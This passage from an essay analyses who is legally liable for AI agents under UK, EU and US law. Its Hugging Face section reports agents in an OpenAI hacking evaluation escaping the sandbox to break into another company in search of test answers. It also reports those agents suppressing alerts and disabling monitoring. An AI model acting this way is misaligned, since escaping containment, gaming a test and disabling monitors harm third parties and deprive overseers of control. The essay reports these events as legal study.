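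The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that many recruitment decisions were solely automated in practice, although most of the employers the ICO spoke to about automated recruitment tools thought the tools merely supported their managers' decisions. In its case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every application, but he reads the green ones closely and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as automated even though he clicked on each one.

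Proper review takes more time than it might seem. Suppose Lena now works in recruitment and receives 300 applications, of which a screening tool has marked 240 red. She can reject those 240 in 12 minutes if she spends three seconds on each, but spending five minutes on each would take 20 hours, and the tool would save her employer very little time. The ICO accepts that these tools exist to reduce human labour. Employers can therefore either have somebody properly review every candidate or admit that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards.

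This resembles the choice in British vehicle law between a car that somebody must watch and one that is safe with nobody watching. In both areas, the organisation can't claim the benefits of automation while relying on a human who is only nominally in charge. If Lena approves 240 rejections without considering them, her employer has taken 240 automated decisions and must give the candidates the safeguards. Lena may have to answer to her manager, but the Act doesn't make her responsible for providing those safeguards.

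The ICO tells organisations to record how the human was involved, and these records would help settle disputes. A log showing 240 rejections in 12 minutes would be strong evidence against the employer. A log showing five minutes on each rejection would be weaker evidence in the employer's favour, because people in the experiments on web agents spent nearly four minutes on an answer and still missed errors.

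The ICO's five points are not yet final guidance. Its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says they will feed into a statutory code of practice on AI. In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

The ICO is also examining AI agents, and its call for evidence closed on 20 November 2026. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, quotes the ICO's director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, as saying that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Hodge (2026), in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*, reported that the warning was for companies, so it settles little about the employee who supervises an agent.

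### The EU AI Act: a competent overseer with a stop button

Unlike data protection law, which deals with decisions about people, the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems themselves. Its rules on human oversight apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including those for recruitment, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure. An agent that writes code and keeps a blog, as MJ Rathbun did, does not count as high-risk just because it acts autonomously.

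Article 14 is mainly addressed to the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing it must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour
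- remain aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 26 covers the deployer, a person or body that uses the system under its own authority in a professional capacity. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk of the kind the Act covers. The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

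If Lena's employer gives her a recruitment system to oversee, the employer is therefore the deployer. The Act uses "operator" as a collective name for providers, deployers, importers and others in the supply chain. An employee appointed under Article 26 is not one of them. Lena would be a deployer only if she used the system professionally under her own authority, for instance as a self-employed recruiter. Consumers who run an agent for purely personal purposes are not deployers, so they have no duties under Article 26.

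In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Htin objects that laws like this one require an overseer to be present without ensuring that the person can do the job. This objection is too harsh on the text of the two articles, which cover training, authority and the design of the controls. But neither specifies how many systems one person may oversee or how long a check should take, and nobody has yet enforced them. Htin also points to a problem that training can't solve. A hospital may buy a system because it finds tumours in patterns that no doctor can see. It then makes little sense to ask a doctor to verify the system's output by eye, and even less to blame the doctor for failing.

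The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation, such as lifts and medical devices.

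Regulators have drawn on Article 14 in the meantime. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, cited it in a 2025 consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention*, as a source of clarification about human involvement under the GDPR. In the final version, the authority asks assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

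### Parliament's frontend and backend operators

The European Parliament once proposed to define the operator of an AI system directly, for the purpose of compensation. Its resolution of 20 October 2020 contained a draft regulation with two kinds of operator:

- A **frontend operator** exercises "a degree of control" over a risk connected with the system's operation, and benefits from that operation.
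- A **backend operator** continuously defines the features of the technology and provides data and essential support, and so also has some control over the risk.

If a bus company runs driverless shuttles and the manufacturer keeps updating and supporting their software, the company is the frontend operator and the manufacturer is the backend operator. Lena, who supervises the shuttles for the company, has some control because she can stop one. It is less clear whether she "benefits", since she earns a wage. The sensible reading is that the benefit goes to her employer, but this was not explicit in the draft. A consumer who runs an agent for personal purposes would both control it and benefit from it, and so would be a frontend operator.

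The draft treated high-risk systems, which an annex was to list, much more strictly than others:

| | High-risk AI systems | Other AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of liability | Strict | Fault, which the operator must disprove |
| Defence of having taken care | None | The operator chose a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed updates |
| Defence that the AI acted autonomously | None | None |
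| Defence of force majeure | Yes | Yes |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes | No |
| Maximum compensation | €2 million for death or injury; €1 million for property damage and some economic losses | Set by national law |

Victims could have claimed the whole amount from any one operator. The operators would then have divided it according to how much control each had over the risk. If a shuttle caused €900,000 of injuries and a court found that the manufacturer had two-thirds of the control, a bus company that paid the full amount could have recovered €600,000 from the manufacturer.

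Under this scheme, an operator who stopped paying attention would still have been an operator. The operator of a high-risk system would have been liable however carefully they monitored it. That makes it a good rule for compensation, similar to the strict liability of a German car's keeper, and explains why it didn't need a test of attention. For other systems, attention would have mattered, and MJ Rathbun's operator, who left the agent running for six days after the attack, would have struggled to prove proper monitoring. But the draft covered harm to someone's reputation only if it was significant and led to a verifiable economic loss.

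Parliament can ask the European Commission for legislation but normally cannot propose it. In September 2022 the Commission chose a different route and made two proposals. One, the AI Liability Directive, would have kept liability based on fault but helped claimants obtain evidence and prove that someone's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw this proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. The EU therefore has no common rule on the liability of operators of AI systems, and claims against users depend mostly on national contract and tort law.

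### Software makers and the new Product Liability Directive

The other proposal became law as the Product Liability Directive of 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. It replaces a 1985 directive, under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. A company that sells an AI agent is therefore strictly liable if a defect in it injures someone, damages their property or destroys their data. The manufacturer also remains responsible for defects that arise after the sale if they result from its updates or its failure to supply updates needed for safety. When judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning.

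Claimants will find it easier to prove their case. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. Htin writes that courts must presume the causal link when an AI system is too complex for the victim to explain. The claimant must still show that the defect or the link is at least likely. A breach of mandatory safety requirements can also create a presumption of defect. But the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will not apply for almost a year, so a missing stop button may not create that presumption until then.

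The directive excludes several kinds of harm. Only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for property used exclusively for professional purposes or for data used even partly for those purposes. Jonas may have a claim if an agent deletes his family photographs, whereas his employer has none for deleted customer records. Medically recognised psychological harm counts, but reputational damage alone doesn't. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is also exempt, which could rule out a claim over a tool that volunteers give away.

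The directive doesn't decide whether the person overseeing an agent was careless, but it makes the answer matter less to an injured stranger's claim against the manufacturer. If a defect and an overseer's inattention together injure a stranger, the manufacturer owes the stranger full compensation and can seek a contribution from the overseer afterwards. In Florida, Tesla owed only its third of the compensation for the Key Largo crash. Under the directive's rule, the victims could have claimed all of it from Tesla, however badly McGee had driven.

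## Who answers for an AI agent under present law

When an AI agent buys the wrong goods, enters a website that has banned it or injures a stranger, data protection law and the EU's AI Act do little to settle who is responsible. Courts have to use the general law of contracts, computer access and negligence, most of which is older than AI agents. Judges decide who made the contract, accessed the computer or was careless, and rarely need to decide who the "operator" was. Their answers depend on whether the overseer is a consumer, an employee or a company.

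### A contract that nobody read

Suppose Jonas now lives in Ohio. He tells a shopping agent to buy a second-hand camera for up to $500 and goes to bed. The agent finds a shop whose software handles its sales, and by morning the two programs have agreed on a price of $480 without any human having seen the terms.

Jonas has probably bought the camera. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model law completed by the Uniform Law Commission in 1999 and adopted by every state except New York. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without an individual's review. Jonas's absence is unlikely to excuse him, because the definition already assumes that no individual reviews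 what the program does.

The official comment on the Act treats such a program as a tool, and the person who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. The drafters were thinking of software that follows fixed instructions. But they foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts free to read the definition accordingly.

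Section 14 rules out only the objection that no person reviewed the transaction. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms and whether a mistake undoes the deal. Section 10 lets an individual avoid the consequences of an error they made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must promptly tell the other side about the error, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. The seller cannot remove this right in its terms and conditions.

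Section 10 most obviously covers a person who types 10 instead of 1 on a website with no confirmation page. Jonas typed nothing, and the Act requires "an error made by the individual". He could consistently argue that if the agent is his tool when it makes a contract, it is also his tool when it makes a mistake, so the error is his. But he would still lose if the shop's software had shown a confirmation page, because his agent would have had a chance to correct the order, even though Jonas never saw the page.

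He would then have to rely on the general law of mistake, which may help if the shop had reason to know that something was wrong. An order for ten identical cameras from a private buyer might be reason enough. The law of mistake would not help him much if the agent had bought one camera that he didn't like.

### Whose visit to Amazon?

An AI agent must access a seller's website before it can buy anything there. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, prohibits unauthorised access to computers and allows victims to sue. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Act. Perplexity is an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for users.

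Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to label the assistant's requests in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block them. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon while the case continued.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that order on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls this the first federal appeals court decision on how the CFAA applies to AI agents. According to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the judges described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it could not itself "access"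 Amazon's computers. They reasoned that the users, rather than Perplexity, had accessed those computers through their own.

So if Jonas sends Comet to Amazon, the visit is legally his, but it does not make him a hacker. The judges worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, and they applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with users, so Jonas risks a closed account or a claim for breach of contract rather than a prosecution.

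The panel limited its ruling to the evidence before it and expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, expects courts to look closely at how much an AI company does to help its users. At some as yet undefined point, the company would become the one acting.

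MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that on 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Perplexity's assistant out. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by evidence from the company's own servers. If Amazon can prove that, the ruling may not survive, since it depends on the facts as the judges understood them.

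Amazon has also begun to block Muse, Meta's personal agent. When it does, it tells customers that access by an unauthorised agent violates conditions they have agreed to, so it is enforcing its rule partly through the person who sent the agent. Before the August ruling, IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* suggested that users might be the more appropriate legal target, because a principal is liable for an agent's conduct. Amazon had tried suspending customers' accounts and then changed its mind, presumably because it wants them to keep shopping there.

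### When a consumer's agent injures a stranger

Contracts and terms of service bind people who agreed to them. A stranger has agreed to nothing and will usually have to prove negligence.

Suppose Jonas asks an agent to sell his old electric bicycle and answer buyers' questions. A buyer asks whether she can charge the battery overnight with another brand's charger. The agent replies that this is perfectly safe. The battery catches fire and burns her flatmate.

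The flatmate cannot sue the agent. As Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, explain, the law treats an AI system as property, with no duties of its own. They compare it to an animal, since the victim of a dog bite sues the owner or keeper. Jonas does have a duty, because anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm must take reasonable care. He might have failed in any of three ways:

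- He chose an agent that was unsuitable for the job, for instance one that he knew invented technical facts.
- He instructed it badly. Telling an agent to answer every question itself, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, is riskier when the questions are about batteries.
- He did not watch it. If the exchange sat in his inbox for six days before the fire, a court could ask why he never read it.

None of these failures can be assumed. The flatmate must show that a reasonable person in Jonas's position would have acted differently and that this would have prevented the fire. A consumer who used a well-known agent with its normal settings for an ordinary sale might well not have been careless. The flatmate would then have to seek compensation from the companies behind the agent, the battery or the charger.

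Jonas's best argument is that he could not have predicted this particular answer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reply, based on court decisions from several common-law countries. The defendant has to foresee the kind of harm, but not exactly how it comes about. Nobody can predict which false statement an agent will make, but anyone who lets one give safety advice can predict that some of it may be wrong. On this view, the user takes on the risk of the agent's unpredictability and cannot use it as an excuse.

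Negligence law covers physical injuries much better than the losses agents more often cause. Courts are generally reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss when the parties are strangers. Reputational damage falls mainly under defamation law, so Shambaugh would have had to show that MJ Rathbun's post contained false statements of fact and, under American law, that its publisher was at least negligent about them. The instruction to respond without asking would have been useful evidence of negligence, if he could have found the person who wrote it.

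### The employee who watches

Suppose Lena works for a wholesaler that gives her twelve AI purchasing agents to supervise, and one of them orders 4,000 office chairs instead of 400.

The supplier's contract is with the wholesaler. Lena is not a party to it, just as an employee who signs an order in the company's name normally doesn't become the buyer. She may lose her job over the chairs, but the supplier ordinarily cannot make her pay for them.

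Responsibility for website access is less clear. The Ninth Circuit attributed access to the user, but its case concerned people shopping for themselves. If Lena runs an agent through the wholesaler's account, both she and the wholesaler could be the user, since the CFAA's word "whoever" includes companies as well as individuals. An employer could not safely assume that only she would be liable, because in *Ryanair v. Booking Holdings*, which IAPP discusses, a court held that someone who directs, induces or controls another person's violation of the CFAA may also be liable for it.

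If one of Lena's agents injures a stranger because she was careless, her employer is liable under *respondeat superior*, the rule that employers answer for wrongs their employees commit within the scope of their employment. Lena is still liable too, so the stranger may sue both, but the employer is more likely to have the money or insurance to pay.

This rule applies only if a human employee was careless. An AI agent is not an employee, so its bad behaviour alone does not make the employer vicariously liable. If three of Lena's agents needed attention at once and she dealt sensibly with the most urgent, she may have done nothing wrong, in which case her employer would not be vicariously liable either. The injured person's claim would then depend on the employer's own decision to give one person twelve agents. Negligence law can deal with that decision directly, and in a case like this it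 probably should. A criminal charge would be harder to redirect from the overseer to the employer, as Vasquez's case shows.

Lena might instead have started using an agent without telling anyone. According to Blycha and colleagues, this now happens inside most organisations, often without the directors' knowledge. They argue that directors ought to know, because they must take reasonable steps to inform themselves about the company. The employer would still usually be responsible to outsiders if Lena was using the agent to do her job. If she broke an internal rule by using it, that would matter more to whether she could be dismissed than to the victim's claim.

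### The company that puts an agent to work

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for what its own chatbot had said. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the reduction within 90 days, which he did. The airline refused the refund because its actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow applications after travel.

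Moffatt took the dispute to the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another.

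The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The case therefore does not establish that a company must honour whatever its chatbot promises. The decision also does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. But the airline's argument would be no stronger if the software had also issued the ticket.

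Responsibility can extend beyond the company that uses an AI agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the supplier of a screening system rather than the employers that had used it. Blycha and colleagues note that in July 2024 a federal court in California allowed a claim that the supplier had acted as the employers' agent. The decision let the case continue but did not settle whether the supplier had discriminated against anyone.

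Companies also have less excuse than consumers for failing to foresee harm from an agent. They can test it before using it, limit its access, keep logs and pay people to watch it. Blycha and colleagues argue that companies know or ought to know about this kind of harm because incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have been published. In their view, a responsible director could not approve such an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it. They want governments to set up a legal registry of AI agents, which gives them a reason to stress the dangers of the present arrangements. Still, a company in December 2026 would find it very hard to convince a court that it had not foreseen that an agent might ignore an instruction.

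### California bars one defence

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, codifies the lesson of *Moffatt*. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Jonas, the wholesaler and the agent's developer would all lose that defence in a Californian court.

AB 316 does not itself establish liability, so the burned flatmate still has to prove that Jonas was careless and that his carelessness caused the fire. Jonas keeps his other defences. He may bring evidence about causation and foreseeability, and he may argue that somebody else was more at fault.

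The permission to dispute foreseeability could let much of the barred argument back in. A lawyer barred from arguing that the agent acted by itself can argue instead that nobody could have expected it to act as it did. The first argument denies that the defendant is the right person to sue, while the second accepts this but denies that the defendant was careless. The evidence for both would be much the same, so a judge would have to keep asking which argument it supports. But if defendants need only foresee the kind of harm, as Blycha and colleagues reply, the second argument will often fail too.

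AB 316 also leaves courts to divide responsibility among the developer, the company that modified the agent and the person who used it. It doesn't define "used". Jonas clearly used the agent that sold his bicycle. It is harder to say whether Lena uses the twelve agents her employer chose, or merely watches them while her employer uses them. The answer may matter little for her, since a victim must still prove that she personally did something wrong.

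### Paying people not to look

Several of these rules depend partly on control. Noam Kolt, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, warns in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that if liability increases with a person's control over an agent, people can reduce their liability by controlling it less.

Two online shops might use the same agent to handle complaints. One caps the refunds the agent can give, reads its messages every day and has somebody ready to stop it. The other gives it full access to customers' accounts and reads none of its messages. If a court asked only which owner was in control when the agent leaked a customer's address, the careful owner would look more responsible for the leak.

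Mukherjee and Chang describe how a user might escape liability for copying by AI agents under American copyright law. A user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user is probably not liable for direct infringement, which requires a deliberate act of copying, because the request was a general one. A second form of liability requires knowledge of the copying, which the user lacked. The remaining form, vicarious liability, requires the "right and ability to supervise" whoever infringed, which is harder to prove when nobody can follow what the agent does.

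This seems to conflict with the Perplexity ruling, where the user was the one acting. The difference is probably that Comet's users had told it to shop on Amazon, whereas the person who wanted a market report had not asked anyone to copy anything. A user can more easily disown an agent's actions when the instruction was less precise. Mukherjee and Chang may be too pessimistic about supervision, however, because a user who can watch the agents work and stop them is arguably able to supervise them, even if the user does not.

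Companies that supply agents may respond to the same incentive. If a supplier becomes legally responsible by doing too much for its users, as Goldman expects, it has a reason to leave checks and warnings to them. Only the supplier could do some of those checks well.

Negligence law avoids much of this problem because failing to supervise can itself be the breach. A court asks how much control a reasonable person would have kept, so the second shop owner gains nothing by reading no messages. The law already treats the inattentive driver of a Level 2 car this way. But a consumer may be unable to supervise a complicated agent however hard they try, and blaming them for that would be unfair. It would then be better to ask whether they should have chosen that agent, with that much access. Few people could lawfully use such an agent if the answer were always no, and Kolt's incentive would remain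 if it were always yes.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents ran on experimental versions of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI was testing their hacking skills in an evaluation that was supposed to take place in an isolated environment. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted roughly two and a half days.

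The complaint describes coordinated action by hundreds of agents that OpenAI should have kept inside its research environment. KQED reports that, according to OpenAI, the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test they were trying to pass. Nobody seems to have asked them to attack it. According to KQED, the models "were told to hack" but not to break into another company.

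OpenAI set the task, ran the agents and could have shut them down, but it apparently did not know it needed to. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and ended it from its own side. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it days later.

| | Part in the task | Ability to stop the attack | Position in California's suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Designed and ran the evaluation | Could shut down the agents, but says it was unaware of the attack | Defendant |
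| OpenAI's staff | Worked on the evaluation for the company | Depended on their access and on what the monitoring showed them | No individual named |
| Hugging Face | None | Could only protect its own systems, and did so | Victim, but not a party |

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November. The complaint also lists 100 unnamed "Does", a standard device in California for adding defendants later. For now, it blames the company and does not name any employee responsible for oversight.

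The California Attorney General's complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It rejects the agents' independence as an explanation and dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. The complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during experiments, that it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and that it admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

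If the state can prove the earlier warnings, OpenAI will find it very hard to argue that the break-in was a surprise. The figure of 80 is harder to interpret without knowing how serious the incidents were or how many came before July. The state says OpenAI refused to provide those details. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company allegedly answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

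Removing safeguards is also weaker evidence of fault than it sounds, because an evaluation of how well a model can hack may need the model to try. The isolation and monitoring then matter much more, since little else protects the public from the agents.

California is suing OpenAI under its law on unfair business practices and claims that the company's conduct is a public nuisance. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Neither claim seems to require proof that anyone at OpenAI wanted the break-in. A charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) would usually require intentional access. If agents are only tools, OpenAI is the obvious party to treat as having accessed Hugging Face, but nobody there is known to have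 intended it. When an agent goes beyond its instructions, therefore, nobody may be guilty of a crime that requires intent.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. He did not argue that the agents were responsible instead of the company. AB 316 might bar that argument, although OpenAI could dispute whether a law about harm "to the plaintiff" applies when the plaintiff is the people of California.

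Pusateri's point about other laboratories is a reasonable complaint about fairness but a weak defence, because if the whole industry knows that agents may escape from tests, each company has more reason to expect it. Alabama's attorney general also blames OpenAI. In August he issued a subpoena over what his office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) calls the company's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards".

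A later disclosure makes it harder to blame individual overseers. Boone reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI said in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An employee waiting for an alert cannot be careless for missing one that an agent has suppressed, but the company can be careless for relying on alerts if it knew that agents might suppress them.

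No court has yet ruled on California's allegations.

### Autonomy as an excuse

None of these rules releases an overseer merely because the agent was autonomous. Under UETA, a contract can bind people who never saw it. *Moffatt* rejected the argument that a chatbot is a separate legal entity, and AB 316 bars defendants in Californian civil cases from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Ninth Circuit excused Perplexity because the users had acted, but this did not change the users' own legal position. The closest thing to an exception is in traffic law, where states such as Florida deem an engaged driving system to be the operator. Their legislatures had to pass special statutes to do that, and the statutes apply to machines that meet a legal definition.

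Autonomy still helps some defendants indirectly. It can make intent impossible to prove, as under the CFAA, or leave a victim unable to show that anyone was careless. This protection comes from a gap in the evidence or in the definition of the offence, and an overseer cannot count on it beforehand. Being careful also doesn't help Jonas until a court agrees that he was. He cannot look up how often he should have read the agent's messages about the battery, whereas a user-in-charge in Britain will be told when she may stop watching the road.

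## Proposals to shift liability as AI agents become more autonomous

In Britain, the user-in-charge of a self-driving car will know in advance when she stops being responsible for the driving. In April 2025, interface, a European technology policy think tank, proposed a similar arrangement for AI agents in cooperation with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Its paper, *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, sorts agents into five levels of autonomy and would shift liability from the user towards the developer as the level rises.

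### Five levels borrowed from cars

Three things separate the levels:

- how wide the agent's functions are, from a few set tasks to open-ended goals
- whether the user or the agent decides when to act and how to do the task
- what the agent can reach, from a closed system to the whole web.

| Level | What the agent does | Who mainly answers, in the summary | Who mainly answers, in the main text | Strict liability |
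|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Narrow tasks with substantial oversight | The user | The user | Unlikely to be justified |
| 3 | More advanced decisions | Responsibility starts to move to developers | The user | Unlikely to be justified |
| 4 | Broad goals, perhaps with built-in checks | The move continues | Less the user | Depends on the checks |
| 5 | Decides and acts with minimal human involvement | More the developer | Less the user | May be justified |

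The summary and the main text are inconsistent about Level 3, and many ordinary agents may belong there. Suppose an agent plans a trip and asks the user to approve each payment. Interface lists approval of financial transactions as a feature of "Level 3 or 4 agents", so this agent could fall on either side of the line in the main text. Its user could not tell in advance who would be liable for a mistake.

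"Developer" here means anyone who builds the underlying model or the software around it. Interface would often hold developers jointly responsible, so that a victim doesn't have to work out which of them caused the fault. It offers the levels as rules of thumb for courts deciding what reasonable care requires, and does not propose a statute that would automatically release anyone from liability.

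### What the UK Act does differently

Interface justifies the scale by writing that under the 2024 Act "users are liable when they are 'in charge' of the vehicle". It infers that users who are clearly in charge of an agent should be liable too. But the Act uses "user-in-charge" for the person who has the immunity. This may be only a slip, since Interface describes the immunity correctly elsewhere in the brief, but it bases its rule for agents on this statement.

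Other parts of the comparison also need correcting:

- Interface says that the law no longer treats the occupant as the driver for liability purposes. Section 49 still treats the user-in-charge as the driver, although section 47 removes criminal liability for how the car drives. Interface does mention that some duties remain, such as checking the insurance and seat belts.
- It describes the Act as a classification by levels of autonomy. The Act has one self-driving test, which a car either passes or fails.
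- It says that developers become directly liable for driving offences. They face regulatory penalties instead.
- It says that the 2018 Act protects users from civil claims. That Act makes the insurer pay first, but leaves the ordinary rules on a driver's negligence in place.

The larger difference is the reason for releasing the user from responsibility. Interface argues that people should be less responsible when they have less control. But Lena is immune even though she can take the wheel of the authorised car whenever she likes. She is immune because a minister has decided that the car drives safely and legally with nobody watching, and because a company has agreed to be responsible for it.

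A highly autonomous agent has not necessarily been shown to be safe. Autonomy describes how seldom an agent involves its user, and we can infer little from that about how often it makes dangerous mistakes. MJ Rathbun seems to have been near the top of the scale, but that is a poor reason to excuse the person who started it. The British model supports a narrower rule, under which the user may stop watching once someone suitable has established that watching is unnecessary.

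### Users who deploy agents carelessly

Interface accepts much of this. It admits that agents have no authorisation scheme, so users have no official "seal of approval" to rely on. The user therefore has to choose an agent more carefully, and the developer has to explain more clearly what the agent can safely do.

The British scheme is also untried, since its main provisions are apparently still not in force. Interface pointed out in 2025 that there was little evidence that the scheme would compensate victims quickly or give companies the right incentives, and there is little more now. The Act measures cars against careful and competent human drivers, as *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) notes, but it is hard to name the equivalent human for an agent that may both write code and negotiate sponsorship deals.

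The most serious drawback Interface acknowledges is that its principle could encourage carelessness. If users of Level 5 agents escape liability, people may deploy them because they expect to be "off the hook". Kolt similarly warns about rewarding people for giving up control, but the problem Interface describes arises earlier, when the user picks the agent.

Some invented figures show how the incentive works. Jonas can spend time he values at $20 checking everything his agent tells the buyers of his electric bicycle. Checking lowers the chance of an injury costing $100,000 from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

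| | Jonas checks | Jonas does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of his time | $20 | $0 |
| Expected cost of injuries | $10 | $100 |
| Total | $30 | $100 |
| Jonas's share if he is always liable | $30 | $100 |
| Jonas's share if the developer is liable for unchecked agents | $30 | $0 |

Checking the agent is worthwhile, and Jonas will do it if he pays for injuries whether or not he checks. If the developer pays whenever the agent works unchecked, Jonas saves $30 by not checking, but the expected cost of injuries rises tenfold.

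The developer could charge $100 for the unchecked mode or remove it, and Jonas would then go back to checking. The objection is therefore weaker against a company that sets prices and knows how its customers use the product. It remains strong against free software such as OpenClaw, which has no price to raise. A developer who charges everyone the same also treats Jonas, whose agent gives advice about batteries, the same as someone whose agent sells paperbacks.

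Interface proposes dividing liability between users and developers. Users would answer for choosing and overseeing the agent, and developers for safety, information and adequate means of oversight. That seems right, and it resembles the British offence of setting off in a car with a badly secured load on the roof, which concerns a decision the user makes before the machine takes over. But it weakens the original promise of freedom from liability for the user of a Level 5 agent, because she may still have been careless in choosing it and cannot know whether she is liable until a court has reviewed her choice.

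Developers could also exploit the levels. Interface hopes developers will add approval steps to keep their agents at Level 3 or 4. But if liability stays with the user up to Level 3, a developer could easily avoid it by adding a prompt that hardly anyone reads. Judging by Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, such prompts would make the user a moral crumple zone without making anyone much safer.

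### Sorting agents by the user's role

Kevin Feng and two colleagues start from the person instead of the machine. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to act without its user. They illustrate each level with the same agent, which has the same tools and the same task of researching and writing a report:

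| Level | The user's role | How the report gets written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the user can edit the plan or take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice, and the user can request changes but not take over |
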